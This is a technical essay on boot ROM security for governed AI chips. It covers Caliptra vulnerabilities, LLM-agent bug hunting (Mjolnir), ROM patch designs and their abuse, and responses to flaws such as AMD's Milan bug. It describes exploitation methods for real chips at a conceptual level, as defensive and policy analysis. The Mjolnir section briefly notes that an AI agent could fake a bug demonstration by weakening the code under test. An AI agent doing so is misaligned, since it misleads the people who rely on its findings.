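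Arm's design also lets the team finish part of the boot code after the silicon is made. The ROM checks this second stage against a stored hash before starting it. The factory stores the second stage in write-once memory, so it becomes as permanent as the ROM, but the team has more time to test it.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists separate version numbers for the hardware design, the ROM and the two stages of updatable firmware. Some ROMs work only with certain hardware versions. ROM version 2.0, for example, needs hardware version 2.0.2 or later. The freeze therefore has to cover both the hardware and the ROM, and a late change to the circuits can invalidate tests the ROM has already passed. Each chip maker decides which release to build, so a correction made a month after that decision is too late for the chip.

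### CVE-2026-11835

Caliptra had its first serious test of this process in August 2026. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in ROM versions 2.1.0 to 2.1.1. The flaw is another race between a check and a use, in the code that runs when Caliptra restarts after a firmware update.

The flaw occurs in subsystem mode, in which Caliptra works with a separate control unit. The ROM checks new firmware in memory outside Caliptra, then copies it in. The chip maker sets aside an area for this, but the ROM didn't check that the address it received was in that area. If the firmware was in unprotected memory, an attacker could alter it between the check and the copy. Caliptra would then run the altered version, but attestation would still report the hash of the version that passed the check.

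This is close to the worst kind of failure for a regulator, since a chip that stops reporting at least attracts attention. In the 2023 audit, Kisliakov and colleagues warned about nearby code, noting that part of the chip could trigger an unexpected reset during an update, and asked for clearer rules on resets. They could not have found the 2026 flaw, because subsystem mode did not exist until version 2.0.

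An attacker must first control the control unit's firmware, and that unit must be able to write to unprotected memory that Caliptra can read. Caliptra's developers rated the flaw medium, at 5.6 out of 10, partly because of these conditions. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-11835* records no known exploitation. But the rating suits a ROM badly because the base score does not reflect whether the flaw can be repaired, and the developers counted no damage beyond Caliptra itself, although the rest of the chip relies on it.

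The public records disagree about which version is safe. Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026), a copy of the official record, lists 2.1.1 as affected and 2.1.2 as unaffected. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in a database that automated scanners use, lists 2.1.1 as both the last affected version and the fixed one. Lutra's record is almost certainly right, because it agrees with the developers' description and OSV's entry contradicts itself. OSV seems to have misread the word "through" when it converted the text, and its record of another Caliptra flaw has the same mistake. A chip maker that trusted the scanner and sent ROM 2.1.1 to the factory could not fix the chips with a later update, as it could with ordinary software.

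None of these records names a manufactured chip that contains the flaw. The dates suggest few exist, because CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the 2.1 hardware design on 15 October 2025, less than ten months before the disclosure. Chips often take longer than that to go from a finished design to a product, though a company could have started from an early version. Axiado, which makes security processors for servers, advertises a Caliptra implementation that it has tested with AMD server platforms, but its description doesn't give a ROM version. Buyers of any Caliptra-based chip would have to ask the maker which ROM it contains.

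### The same project, with and without updates

A flaw in Caliptra's runtime firmware, published about six weeks earlier, had a higher severity score but was much easier to fix. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), the firmware misinterpreted a function's result, which let an attacker bypass the check on new firmware for the control unit during an update that doesn't interrupt the chip. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) credits Nvidia's Offensive Security Research team with the discovery and rates its severity 7.2 (high). Versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 of the runtime firmware are unaffected, so chip makers can fix chips already in use with an update.

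An attacker could also combine the two flaws. Exploiting the ROM flaw requires control of the control unit's firmware, and a flaw that lets unapproved control-unit firmware through is one possible way to gain that control. Updating the runtime firmware therefore also makes the ROM flaw harder to exploit. A chip's holder who wanted to exploit the ROM flaw would have a reason to refuse the update, or to return to an older signed version if the maker has not raised the minimum version number.

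A third flaw was in both the ROM and the updatable firmware, because the two share code, as Apple's SecureROM and iBoot do. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) records that a token for opening the debugging interface on one chip could also work on another chip with the same unlocking authority. The flaw's severity score is only 1.8. A maker can replace the faulty check in the firmware, but the copy in the ROM will remain for the life of the chip.

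### Searching for flaws with AI agents

The *Mjolnir* study tested whether programs built on large language models could find boot ROM flaws before manufacture. According to the researchers, general-purpose AI tools do poorly on this code because they lack information about which inputs are untrusted on a particular chip, and because many flaws cause no crash. Mjolnir therefore first gives its AI agents a description of the project's design and a threat model of at most 90 lines.

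One agent then reads each source file and proposes possible flaws, and another merges duplicates. A third tries to refute each remaining finding, and a fourth writes a test that triggers each surviving flaw in the project's own test system. An automatic check marks the demonstration as unverified if the agent changed anything except test code, since an agent could otherwise "prove" a flaw by weakening the program. The reviewing agent then examines the test and its output.

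To measure how many real bugs the tool misses, the researchers ran it on an old release of Caliptra's core firmware that contained the 34 known bugs. Maintainers had fixed all of them after the two AI models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the fixes. Mjolnir found 10 of the bugs with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cheaper model per word of text, and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. The best simple agent without Mjolnir's extra machinery found 7 with Flash and 12 with Argon.

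At least eleven of the 34 bugs involve ROM code, judging by the files and descriptions in the study. Seven are in the ROM's own files and four in shared code that the ROM uses. Argon found and kept one of the eleven, CVE-2026-11835. Flash also found it, but the reviewing agent dismissed it as harmless, a serious mistake for a ROM. Mjolnir dismissed eight of the 18 known bugs that Flash had spotted. A ROM team would do better to have engineers read the rejected findings too, since checking a false alarm takes far less effort than a silicon revision.

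Both models' final reports omitted all seven bugs that maintainers had classed as hardening, three of which were in the ROM. Both models also missed ten bugs that were more serious. Finding most of these required knowledge of an outside standard or of how the hardware behaves across resets. One of the ten appears to be the ROM's failure to lock some of the chip's identity keys. Mjolnir assumes that the hardware outside the code it scans follows its specification, so it could have missed the controller fault behind usbliter8 in a search of Apple's ROM code.

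The researchers also looked for new bugs, and maintainers confirmed 64 findings as security-relevant and previously unknown. Most concerned code that a maker can update:

| Code that the tool scanned | Confirmed new findings | Can the maker update it after sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware | 37 | Yes |
| Caliptra control unit, ROM and communication code | 9 | Not the ROM |
| Caliptra's service for deriving device identities | 0 | Yes |
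| OpenTitan's ROM_EXT | 3 | Yes |
| OpenTitan hardware design | 5 | No |
| OpenPRoT, firmware for security chips on server boards | 10 | Yes |

At most nine of the 64 findings are in ROM code, and another five are in circuits that are just as permanent. The 37 findings in the runtime firmware include repeats, because three models scanned it three times each and the researchers counted every confirmed report. The researchers withheld the details until the projects could fix the flaws.

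Caliptra maintainers often disagreed about whether a finding was "security-relevant". When more than one of them judged the same finding, pairs of judgements agreed only 51% of the time, no better than chance by the study's statistical measure. One maintainer gave more weight to whether an attacker could use the flaw by itself, and another to whether a required defence was missing. The second standard is safer for a ROM, because someone may find a flaw years later that the missing defence would have stopped.

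### How many runs are enough

One scan is too few. Five runs of Mjolnir with Flash on the same runtime firmware found 25 distinct issues, of which 16 appeared in only one run and three in all five. Issues were matched by file and line number, which is approximate, and the experiment was not repeated on ROM code.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. A common formula, due to Anne Chao, uses the number of species that turned up in exactly one sample and in exactly two. Here those numbers are 16 and 5, which gives

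25 + (4/5) × (16 × 15) / (2 × 6) = 41.

By this rough estimate, the same tool and model could have found at least 16 more issues. The estimate excludes any bug the model would never find, however often it ran.

A scan of the runtime firmware took about two hours and cost about $180 with Flash or $31 with Argon, which used fewer steps. Dozens of runs with several models would cost much less than a 30-person-day audit, but they would not replace it, because the tool mostly missed flaws in areas where a specialist who knows the standards and the hardware is strongest.

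### Better tools for both sides

Three projects already run Mjolnir on proposed changes to their code, and it examined more than 800 of them in four months. Used this way, a tool can stop a bug from entering the ROM. An early prototype also found CVE-2026-7328, a flaw in Caliptra's runtime firmware, which shows that the approach works outside a benchmark. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity.

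However, the maker's search ends when the ROM is frozen, while an attacker can keep searching for as long as the chip is in use. The jump from 10 known bugs to 17 on the same code with a different model suggests how many flaws a later model might find in a ROM that an earlier one had cleared. Attackers will be able to use the models of 2030 on chips sold in 2026. The new tools also help ordinary holders of chips more than they help states, which could always afford expert teams.

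Open-source ROMs make attacks easier in one respect, because their bug fixes are public. The list of 34 bugs came from reading 295 changes to Caliptra's code, and only five of the bugs had an official advisory. A chip maker who relies on advisories would miss the other 29, while anyone who reads the change log could learn which flaws remain in chips with the older ROM. axi0mX found checkm8 in a similar way, by comparing two versions of iBoot. CHIPS Alliance could reduce the risk by stating for every fix whether it affects a released ROM.

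Keeping the code secret would delay attackers, but probably not for long. Researchers used voltage faults to extract the ROMs of the Tegra X1 and X2, and AI tools that analyse firmware without its source code already exist for household devices. Secrecy would also have kept out some of the people who found Caliptra's flaws in time.

On balance the tools should favour a maker who uses them thoroughly before the freeze, because it can still fix everything it finds. A small ROM contains a limited number of bugs, so repeated searches should eventually stop finding new ones. A maker who scans once and ships benefits much less and still faces attackers with the same tools. A regulator can ask for the record of scans, including the models used, the number of runs and the findings that engineers rejected. The maker should also rescan each ROM it has sold whenever a stronger model comes out, so that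 it may learn of a flaw before the chip's holder does.

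## Building a way to repair the ROM

Even a thorough search before the ROM design is frozen will miss some flaws, so the designer has to decide whether the maker should be able to correct the ROM later. The designer can add a ROM patch mechanism, a circuit that delivers something else to the processor in place of the stored instructions. This works because the processor acts only on what the memory circuits deliver to it. The designer can also keep the ROM small and have it hand over early to a boot stage that the maker can replace, which leaves less to patch.

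Chipmakers also use ROM patches to fix ordinary faults, because they often have to finish the ROM before the rest of the product. Laura Abbott of the server maker Oxide Computer reports in *Exploiting Undocumented Hardware Blocks in the LPC55S69* (2021) that several patches in an NXP chip only adjust power settings. Most of the twelve patches in the Switch's Tegra X1 adjust clocks, USB settings or the way the chip wakes from sleep.

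### Patches held in fuses

The Tegra X1 is the clearest example, because Switchbrew explains each of its patches. At start-up, its ROM loads the patches from fuses into circuits called comparators. Each comparator supplies a replacement value when the boot processor reads from a particular address.

A replacement on the X1 is only 16 bits long, which is enough to change a constant or cancel a function call. For a longer fix, the replacement can be a jump to a routine that the ROM has copied from the fuses into working memory. Eight of the twelve patches work this way. One checks the size of the firmware that the chip restores after sleep and halts the chip if that firmware would overflow internal memory.

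Each comparator takes up circuit area, and fuses hold little data. The X1 sets aside 2,560 bits of fuses for patches, or about 320 bytes. Other designs have similar limits, according to Microchip's *Flash Patch Breakpoint (FPB)*, Embassy's *Struct Rompatchcntl* and studies of NXP and AMD processors discussed below:

| Mechanism | Places it can override | Size of each replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Tegra X1 | 12 in the console that reverse engineers read | 16 bits, or a jump to a longer routine |
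| NXP LPC55S69 | 8 or 16 (Abbott gives both figures) | 32 bits, or a jump to a longer routine |
| NXP i.MX RT1062 | At least 8 | One word, or a longer routine |
| Arm's flash patch unit | 6 instructions and 2 data values | One instruction or data value |
| AMD K8 and K10 microcode | 8 | A jump to a small patch memory |

The factory can correct each new batch of chips without new masks by burning patches into their fuses. According to MITRE, patches can also be burned in the field if the chip's maker has left the fuses writable. A blown fuse can't be reset, so a mistaken patch is permanent unless the designer has reserved a bit to cancel each entry.

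Reading fuses takes very little code, so a fuse patch can correct almost everything the ROM does afterwards. It can't correct the code that runs before the patches load, a faulty circuit, or anything that needs more space than the fuses offer, such as a new signature algorithm. On Apple's A12, for example, a patch could have corrected the filter setting that usbliter8 relies on, but not the USB controller's arithmetic. The patch loader can also limit how many patches the ROM reads, so on the X1+ the first patch alters the loader to let the ROM read more.

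### Patches loaded as signed data

Intel since 1995 and AMD since 1999 have built processors that accept patches as data. These patches correct microcode, the internal programs that carry out complicated instructions, much of which is in read-only memory. Boot ROM designers can copy the method, and researchers have studied it closely. Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode*, worked out how it operates on AMD's K8 and K10 processors:

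1. The computer's start-up firmware or operating system places a patch file in main memory and gives the processor its address.
2. The processor checks the file. The K8 and K10 verified only a checksum, which anyone can compute. Intel has signed its patches since 1995, and AMD introduced strong cryptographic protection in 2011.
3. The processor copies the new microcode into a small on-chip memory and loads eight registers with the ROM addresses to intercept.
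4. When the processor reaches one of those addresses, it runs the code in the patch memory, which can then jump back into the ROM.

*An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) notes that makers can correct errors with microcode updates, without recalling products. The patch memory loses its contents at every reset, so the computer has to supply the update again each time.

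A boot ROM could do the equivalent by reading a patch file from flash memory, verifying the maker's signature and then loading the comparators. The patch could still override only a small number of places, but flash has room for much longer replacement routines than fuses do. The maker could issue a patch at any time in the chip's life. The ROM should first copy the file into memory that nothing else can write to, and check it there. Otherwise the file could be changed between being checked and being used, the same race condition that Caliptra's ROM had in 2026.

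A signed patch can't correct any code the ROM runs before accepting it, including the flash driver, the file parser, the hashing and the signature check. Someone with the chip can also erase the flash, which removes the patch, and the ROM then enters recovery mode with its original flaws. Most known boot ROM flaws were in recovery code, so a signed patch would offer little protection against them unless the ROM required the patch to enter recovery mode. That requirement would block recovery on chips with damaged flash, which are the ones that need it. Fuse patches avoid this problem because erasing the flash doesn't remove them.

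### A thin ROM and an updatable stage

With a thin ROM, the maker replaces the whole next stage instead of overriding ROM code. The Tegra boot ROM already partly follows this design. According to NVIDIA's *Understanding the Boot Flow Process*, it reads a table to locate the first stage, then authenticates and starts that stage. OpenTitan goes further by keeping its main recovery loader and most of its certificate handling out of the ROM.

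The updatable stage can be as large as the flash allows, and the maker can rewrite all of it at any time. But an update can't change the ROM that loads it, so the method only fixes flaws in code that the designer moved out of the ROM. It also needs a fuse counter that blocks old versions, like Caliptra's. The counter in NVIDIA's *Bootloader Ratcheting* still lets new versions run on older chips, so one repaired version can work on several generations of chips.

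Designers can combine the methods, using fuse patches for the part of the ROM that first handles outside data and an updatable stage for the rest. Signed ROM patches are harder to justify on a chip with a thin ROM, because the ROM has almost finished its work by the time it can verify a patch.

### One flaw that a patch can fix and one that it can't

The Tegra X1's USB flaw needed only a tiny repair. Each USB request includes a 16-bit length, and the ROM trusted it. In the second batch of repaired consoles, one replaced instruction makes the ROM set the upper eight bits of that length to zero. A request for the maximum then changes as follows:

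65,535 = (256 × 255) + 255 becomes (256 × 0) + 255 = 255.

An overflow of at most 255 bytes is far too short to reach the return information that the attack had to overwrite. Normal two-byte requests still work.

This fix is cruder than the one Temkin recommended, which limited each reply to the length of the real answer. A patched console can presumably still return some stray bytes of working memory, but that does not give an attacker control. The factory put the new patch in an entry that an older USB patch had occupied, which suggests no entries were free. Consoles already sold couldn't receive the patch because the factory had locked their patch fuses.

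A patch cannot reliably fix a flaw in the signature check, however, because the ROM uses the faulty check at startup to decide whether to accept the patch. If the check accepts some forged signatures, an attacker who can forge them can replace the maker's signed patch with another that the ROM will also accept. The attacker's patch can then approve any firmware.

AMD faced nearly this problem with EntrySign, a flaw in how its Zen processors verify microcode patches. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, quotes the Google researchers who found it. AMD had used a function called CMAC as a hash, but CMAC is safe only while its key is secret, and every chip needs the same key to verify patches. From Zen 1 until at least Zen 4, AMD used an example key published in a US government standard. With that key, the researchers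 forged patches that the processors accepted as AMD's.

AMD was able to repair this with an update only because the chip contained a second processor, the AMD Secure Processor, that the flaw hadn't compromised. The update gives the main cores a new checking routine with a proper hash function. An accompanying update to the Secure Processor ensures that the new routine is in place before the main cores can load a forged patch. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) adds that a complete fix requires new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer, because operating system updates take effect too late. Someone who has the chip and wants to load forged patches can keep the old firmware.

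Fuse patches burned at the factory avoid the problem because the ROM applies them without checking a signature. One such patch on the Tegra X1 corrects the address the ROM uses when it verifies firmware after sleep. For signed patches, a designer can require two signatures of unrelated types, as OpenTitan can for its first mutable stage. A weakness in one algorithm then isn't enough to forge a patch, so the maker can still safely repair that weakness. Two signatures don't help if the flaw is in the code that reads the patch file before either check.

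### The NXP repair path that helped attackers

In 2020 Oxide was considering NXP's LPC55S69, a small processor marketed for security, as the root of trust for its servers. NXP had not published the ROM's code, so Abbott reverse engineered it and found an undocumented circuit. At start-up, the ROM reads NXP's patches from a protected area of flash and loads them into this circuit. Customers can't rewrite that area, so the patches stored there were reasonably safe.

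The ROM-patching circuit remained open after start-up to every program on the chip, including those with the fewest privileges. Trusted software continues to call functions in NXP's ROM after start-up, such as one that checks whether firmware is genuine. An untrusted program could override such a function and gain the caller's privileges the next time trusted software used it. Abbott showed that an attacker could make the firmware check approve anything. The circuit's small patch capacity did not prevent such attacks, because changing a single 32-bit word was enough to make another ROM check always report success.

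INCIBE's *CVE-2021-31532* (2021), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, lists the same circuit in several other LPC55 and i.MX RT chips and rates the flaw 6.8 out of 10. The attack did not break secure boot because a reset clears the changes. A lock that blocks access to the circuit until the next reset would have prevented the attack, but NXP's hardware doesn't have one. Customers could block access with the chip's memory protection, but they had little reason to because they did not know about the circuit. Arm had foreseen the danger and forbids its own patch unit in chips with this type of security partition.

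A year later, Oxide found another flaw in the same ROM, CVE-2022-22819. The discoverer's account, *Another vulnerability in the LPC55S69 ROM* (Abbott, 2022), locates it in the code that installs signed firmware updates. That account is a better authority than *SoK* (Tan, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security in small Arm processors, which places the flaw in the patch controller. The ROM copied the start of an update into a fixed-size buffer before checking the signature, and it took the amount to copy from the update itself. An attacker could therefore run code with an unsigned update. The ROM had not yet hidden the chip's unique secret, so the attacker could also copy the secret and derive the chip's attestation keys elsewhere.

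This flaw was another missing length check, and the chip had a circuit for overriding ROM instructions. Yet NXP confirmed that fixing the flaw required a new ROM and new versions of the chips. Customers can't write to the patch area, which would explain why chips already sold stayed vulnerable, but not why NXP couldn't patch new ones at the factory. NXP gave its customers the details only under a non-disclosure agreement. The remaining defence was to disable the update mode and install firmware another way.

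AMD's K7, the company's first processor with patchable microcode, had a defective update mechanism, according to Koppe and colleagues. A designer who adds a repair path therefore needs to test it as carefully as the ROM. A repair path also complicates attestation because, as Abbott points out, a patchable ROM no longer guarantees that the same code runs at every start. A chip that reports its firmware should also report its active ROM patches, or a remote party can't know which code took the first measurement.

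### When to close the path

A designer can lock the patch fuses at the factory, lock them when the chip first enters service, or accept new patches throughout the chip's life. Whichever they choose, the hardware should also lock the comparators at every start, as soon as the ROM has loaded the patches. This would have stopped the first NXP attack, and it leaves the ROM just as repairable because the ROM can load different patches at the next start.

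Locking the patch mechanism at the factory leaves the chip's holder no patch mechanism to attack, but it also leaves every flaw found later in place. This is a reasonable choice for a very small ROM that has been formally verified and repeatedly searched for flaws, but a poor one for a ROM with a USB recovery mode, as the Tegra X1 showed.

**Closing the patch path at first use**, when the buyer installs the chip, lets the maker repair chips in warehouses and in transit. This would help most when someone finds a flaw during the first months of sales, as with the Switch. But the holder decides when a chip enters service, so a holder who wants an unpatched chip will install it quickly. Anyone who intercepts a shipment also has access to the open path, so patches still need signatures.

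If the maker never disables ROM patching, it can correct flaws found years later, which matters for AI chips because attackers' tools keep improving. However, this leaves a permanent way to change the chip's most trusted code. If the patches are signed files, the chip's holder can remove them. Burning them into fuses prevents removal, but the holder can still refuse to install them.

Open fuses are dangerous if the hardware doesn't control who can write to them. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, studied AMD's Milan generation of server processors. AMD had stopped software from reading the fuses that hold critical secrets but had not properly restricted writing. The researchers used an old flaw in the security processor's boot ROM to run their own code there. They could then burn their own public key into the chip, load malicious firmware labeled with a newer version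 number, and extract the root secret behind the chip's attestation keys. The attack ran entirely in software.

The safest way to keep a patch path open on a governed AI chip is probably to let only the ROM write the patch fuses, and only after it has verified a patch and before any replaceable code runs. The ROM would lock the fuses again before handing over control, so an attacker who later took over the main firmware could not access them.

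### Who may sign a patch

Usually the chip maker alone signs patches. It knows the design and can respond quickly, but a single stolen key, dishonest employee or government order is enough to change every chip of that model. *Patchlings* (2026), a system for repairing car electronics while they run, similarly assumes that either the car maker or the component maker signs each patch, with the key for verifying it installed in advance.

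Joint signing removes the single point of failure. If a chip requires signatures from any *k* of *n* authorised signers, an attacker has to obtain *k* keys, and patches can still be signed when up to *n* − *k* signers are unavailable. With two of three, one stolen key isn't enough to forge a patch, and one missing signer can't block a repair. Requiring all three raises the number of keys an attacker needs, but it lets any one signer block a patch by refusing to sign or losing its key. The extra signature checks add permanent code to the ROM, though they mostly repeat a check it already contains.

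The choice of signers matters more than their number. Caliptra's ROM already requires signatures from both the maker and the chip's owner for firmware, and a chip maker could extend that rule to ROM patches. The rule protects a cloud company from its supplier, but on a governed chip the owner may be the adversary who benefits from the flaw, and the rule would let it veto repairs. A better group would be the maker, the regulator and an independent laboratory, with any two able to approve a patch.

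A public body could also sign patches alone, which would stop the maker from weakening the rule for its customers. But a regulator rarely understands a chip's circuits as well as the company that designed them, and it would depend on the maker to write the patches. Its key would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. If the rule came from a treaty, the other parties would have little reason to trust a key held by one government.

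### Secret and coerced patches

The main objection to an open path is that whoever controls it could use it against the chips' owners. A patch changes code that runs before any of the owner's software, and the owner can't inspect most of what follows. A maker or government could order a patch that stops the chip on a certain date, weakens its random numbers or copies its secrets, and could restrict that patch to a few chip identifiers. Koppe and colleagues showed that such tampering is feasible by building hidden backdoors in microcode, including some that an ordinary web page could trigger.

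The maker can already disable a GPU and do much of the spying through signed firmware, so a customer who trusts Nvidia to sign the main firmware has already given it these powers. But a ROM patch can do two things that a firmware update can't. It can alter the code that measures the firmware, so that attestation reports a good version while a bad one runs, and it can survive every later update if the maker burns it into fuses. The objection therefore applies mainly to patches that affect measurement and to permanent ones.

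**Public logs.** The chip could accept a patch only with proof that it appears in a public list to which entries can be added but never removed. A patch made for a single customer would then be visible to everyone. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The log shows only that a patch exists, so outside experts would also need the ROM's source code to judge what it does. An isolated chip also can't tell whether it has seen the same log as everyone else unless several independent parties sign the log. Publishing a patch also reveals the flaw it fixes, as Apple's fix to iBoot revealed checkm8. To delay this, the log could list only the patch's hash at first and publish the contents after most chips have received the patch.

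Joint signatures make coercion harder if the signers answer to different governments, but offer less protection if they are all in one country, where a single law could compel them together.

**Holder consent.** The chip could install a permanent patch only after its holder sets a switch on the board or signs a request. An honest company would then know about every change and could have it examined first, but an adversary would withhold consent. A regulator could tolerate this if it had another way to control the chip, such as licences that expire, and required the patch for renewal.

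All of these replies still require some trust, but logs and joint signatures together would make a secret patch hard to arrange and likely to be discovered. The holder's consent adds most when the holder has more to fear from the signers than the regulator has from the holder. Governed chips are meant for the opposite case, in which the regulator has more to fear from the holder.

### What the AI chip makers have published

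Nvidia, AMD and Google do not appear to have publicly described a ROM patch feature in any of their AI accelerators. The Linux kernel documentation describes the ROM of Nvidia's FSP, the security processor in its data-centre GPUs, as immutable. AMD publishes updates for its processors' microcode and its security processors' replaceable firmware. But Shen and Qin describe the security processor and the hardware around it as a closed system, and say AMD hasn't documented its protections for the root secret.

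This is weak evidence that the feature is missing. Outsiders learned most of what they know about the Tegra X1's patches by reading fuses, and NXP left its patch circuit out of the manual. Start-up logs from one of Nvidia's newer embedded processors include a boot ROM patch version number read from a fuse, so the company evidently still uses the technique in some products and may well use it in its GPUs.

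A regulator can't assess the risk from a patch mechanism it doesn't know about, and an undocumented one is the hardest to defend, as Oxide found. Before approving a chip, the regulator should ask the maker whether the ROM can be patched, how many patch entries remain free, what locks the patch mechanism and when, and who holds the signing keys. It should also ask for a laboratory to confirm the answers on finished chips, because a lock in the design may not work in the silicon.

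## Responding when a boot ROM is broken

A chip maker often can't remove a boot ROM flaw found years after the chip went on sale, because many chips have no ROM patch mechanism and others have one that was locked at the factory. The maker and the regulator can still decide which affected chips to keep trusting, and for what. To decide, they need to know which chips have the flaw, which secrets it exposes, whether an attacker needs physical access, and whether the damage lasts past a restart.

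### What to establish first

A list of affected chips can easily leave out products, because one ROM often goes into several of them. AMD disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of its Milan server processors in November 2021, and MITRE's *CVE-2021-26315* (2021) lists only the server line. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), an advisory about the same flaw, adds an embedded version and the Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors. A regulator also has to match the maker's serial numbers against its own register of holders to find out who has the chips.

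The secrets a flaw exposes depend mostly on when the attacker gains control. On the Tegra X1, the attacker's code took control before the ROM hid the keys, so it could read them all. checkm8 gave similar control of Apple's main processor, but the Secure Enclave had separate keys that the attacker couldn't read. The maker must also find out whether each secret belongs to one chip or to the whole model, because extracting a shared key from one chip exposes it for all of them.

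Makers often take no action on a flaw if exploiting it requires physical access. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD declines to provide a fix for an attack that requires access to the motherboard, because its published threat model excludes such attacks. A regulator can't exclude them, since the holder of a governed chip has the motherboard. Whether an attack needs physical access still matters, because a flaw that can be exploited without it also threatens honest holders, whose chips an intruder could take over without their knowledge.

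checkm8 leaves nothing running after a restart. But on a chip that loads its firmware from a separate flash memory, an attacker can store altered firmware there so that the attack repeats at every start. A key the attacker has copied remains useful after any restart, and after any update that doesn't change the key.

### What each measure restores

| Measure | What it restores | What it leaves broken |
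|---|---|---|
| Patch | Secure boot on chips that install it | Chips whose holders refuse it; secrets that someone has already copied |
| New keys | Trust in reports from updated chips | Attackers can still run their own code on old firmware; no benefit if the chip's root secret has leaked |
| Refusing attestations | Protection for whoever relies on the reports | The chip still works offline |
| Inspection | Knowledge of one chip's condition on one day | Everything after the visit; whether someone has copied a key |
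| Silicon revision | All chips made from then on | All chips already sold |
| Replacement | Full trust, for each chip that comes back | Chips that holders keep |

Refusing attestations is the fastest of these measures, because it requires no action from the holder and no change to the chip. But it hurts honest owners if no patch is ready, so the maker should have one available before the regulator sets a deadline.

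Inspectors shouldn't rely on what a suspect chip reports about itself. They can read its flash memory with an external programmer and compare the contents with the maker's official image. They should also disconnect the power completely, because a compromised device can fake a restart, as with the Qualcomm flaw.

### The flaw in AMD's Milan processors

AMD introduced Milan, its third generation of EPYC server processors, in 2021. Its SEV-SNP feature encrypts the memory of a cloud customer's virtual machine so that the cloud company can't read it. A small security processor inside the chip, with its own boot ROM, manages the encryption keys and signs attestation reports. The customer checks a report before sending confidential data. The cloud company is in much the same position as the holder of a governed AI chip, since it has the hardware and the protection is directed against it.

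NIST's *CVE-2021-26315* describes the flaw as a failure to check decrypted firmware properly. AMD used to ship some of the security processor's firmware encrypted, and the ROM checked AMD's signature before decrypting it. According to Shen and Qin, the signature covered only the encrypted version. An attacker who could change the decryption key could therefore change what the processor ran without invalidating the signature. AMD protected the decryption key with another key, but that key is the same in every Milan chip.

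AMD's first Zen processors didn't have this problem because their signature covered the decrypted firmware. On Zen 4 and Zen 5, the signature still covers the encrypted firmware, but the processor also compares the decrypted firmware with a hash in the signed header. Either method would have protected Milan.

AMD published few details about the flaw in 2021, and nobody had publicly shown that it could be exploited. Shen and Qin built a working attack, MilanLaunchy, and reported it privately to AMD in January 2026. AMD asked them to keep it confidential until it published its advisory on 12 May. The attack ran their own firmware on an ordinary server's security processor while the operating system started normally. It requires no physical access, but the attacker must have full control of the server's software, including the ability to rewrite its flash memory, as an administrator at a cloud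 company would.

AMD accurately states that the attack is "not possible on modern firmware", but Milan's ROM accepts any release that AMD ever signed because it doesn't enforce a minimum version for the first mutable stage. Anyone who controls the flash can therefore reinstall a release from 2021 and bring back the flaw.

AMD left the flaw in place and made the old firmware useless for attestation. Shen and Qin found two changes in the firmware package called MilanPI 1.0.0.3. AMD raised the security version number of the first mutable stage, which changed the keys the chip uses to sign reports. It also stopped shipping encrypted firmware. Without that change, an attacker could have misused a newer encrypted image in the same way and obtained the newer keys.

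Public records differ on which version introduced the protection. AMD's 2026 advisory gives version 1.0.0.3, while MITRE lists everything before 1.0.0.4 as affected. Shen and Qin's analysis supports the earlier version, but a cautious customer could require the later one.

### Keys that depend on the firmware version

AMD could do this only because Milan was its first generation with version-bound keys, secrets derived from both the chip and its firmware's version number. Each chip in Naples, the generation AMD introduced in 2017, had one identity key for life. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, extracted that key from three EPYC processors by exploiting bugs in the updatable firmware.

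AMD had already fixed the bugs, but Naples chips still accepted old signed firmware. An attacker could therefore bring the bugs back, copy a chip's report-signing key and use it to sign reports claiming any firmware version. AMD told the researchers that it could revoke the key that had signed the old firmware. That would have kept the old firmware off the chips, but a report-signing key copied earlier would still have worked, and customers couldn't check whether the change had been made on a server.

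A key from one chip also endangered virtual machines on other chips. When a cloud company moves a virtual machine between servers, the first server checks the second server's identity and then sends it the machine's memory keys. Buhren and colleagues showed that an attacker with any chip's identity key could pose as the second server and receive the memory keys, even if the first server was fully up to date.

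They proposed deriving the identity key from the firmware version as well as the chip's secret. AMD's version uses a chain of hashes. A hash is easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the input. Suppose a chip has a root secret *R* in its fuses and its firmware can have versions 1 to 4. Each version has its own secret:

K<sub>4</sub> = H(R), K<sub>3</sub> = H(K<sub>4</sub>), K<sub>2</sub> = H(K<sub>3</sub>), K<sub>1</sub> = H(K<sub>2</sub>).

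At start-up the ROM reads the version number of the firmware it is about to run. It hashes *R* once for version 4, twice for version 3, and so on. It gives the firmware only the resulting secret, then blocks access to *R* until the next restart. The firmware derives its signing key from that secret.

| Firmware installed | Secrets it can compute | Can it sign a report as version 3? |
|---|---|---|
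| Version 4 | K<sub>4</sub>, K<sub>3</sub>, K<sub>2</sub>, K<sub>1</sub> | Yes |
| Version 3 | K<sub>3</sub>, K<sub>2</sub>, K<sub>1</sub> | Yes |
| Version 2 | K<sub>2</sub>, K<sub>1</sub> | No |
| Version 1 | K<sub>1</sub> | No |

Suppose versions 1 and 2 have a flaw and version 3 fixes it. An attacker who reinstalls version 2 gets K<sub>2</sub> and can hash it to get K<sub>1</sub>. To sign as version 3, they would need K<sub>3</sub>, which would mean reversing the hash. They can still control the old firmware, but they can't pass it off as the repaired version. In practice, AMD's chain allows 256 versions, and each layer of replaceable firmware has its own chain.

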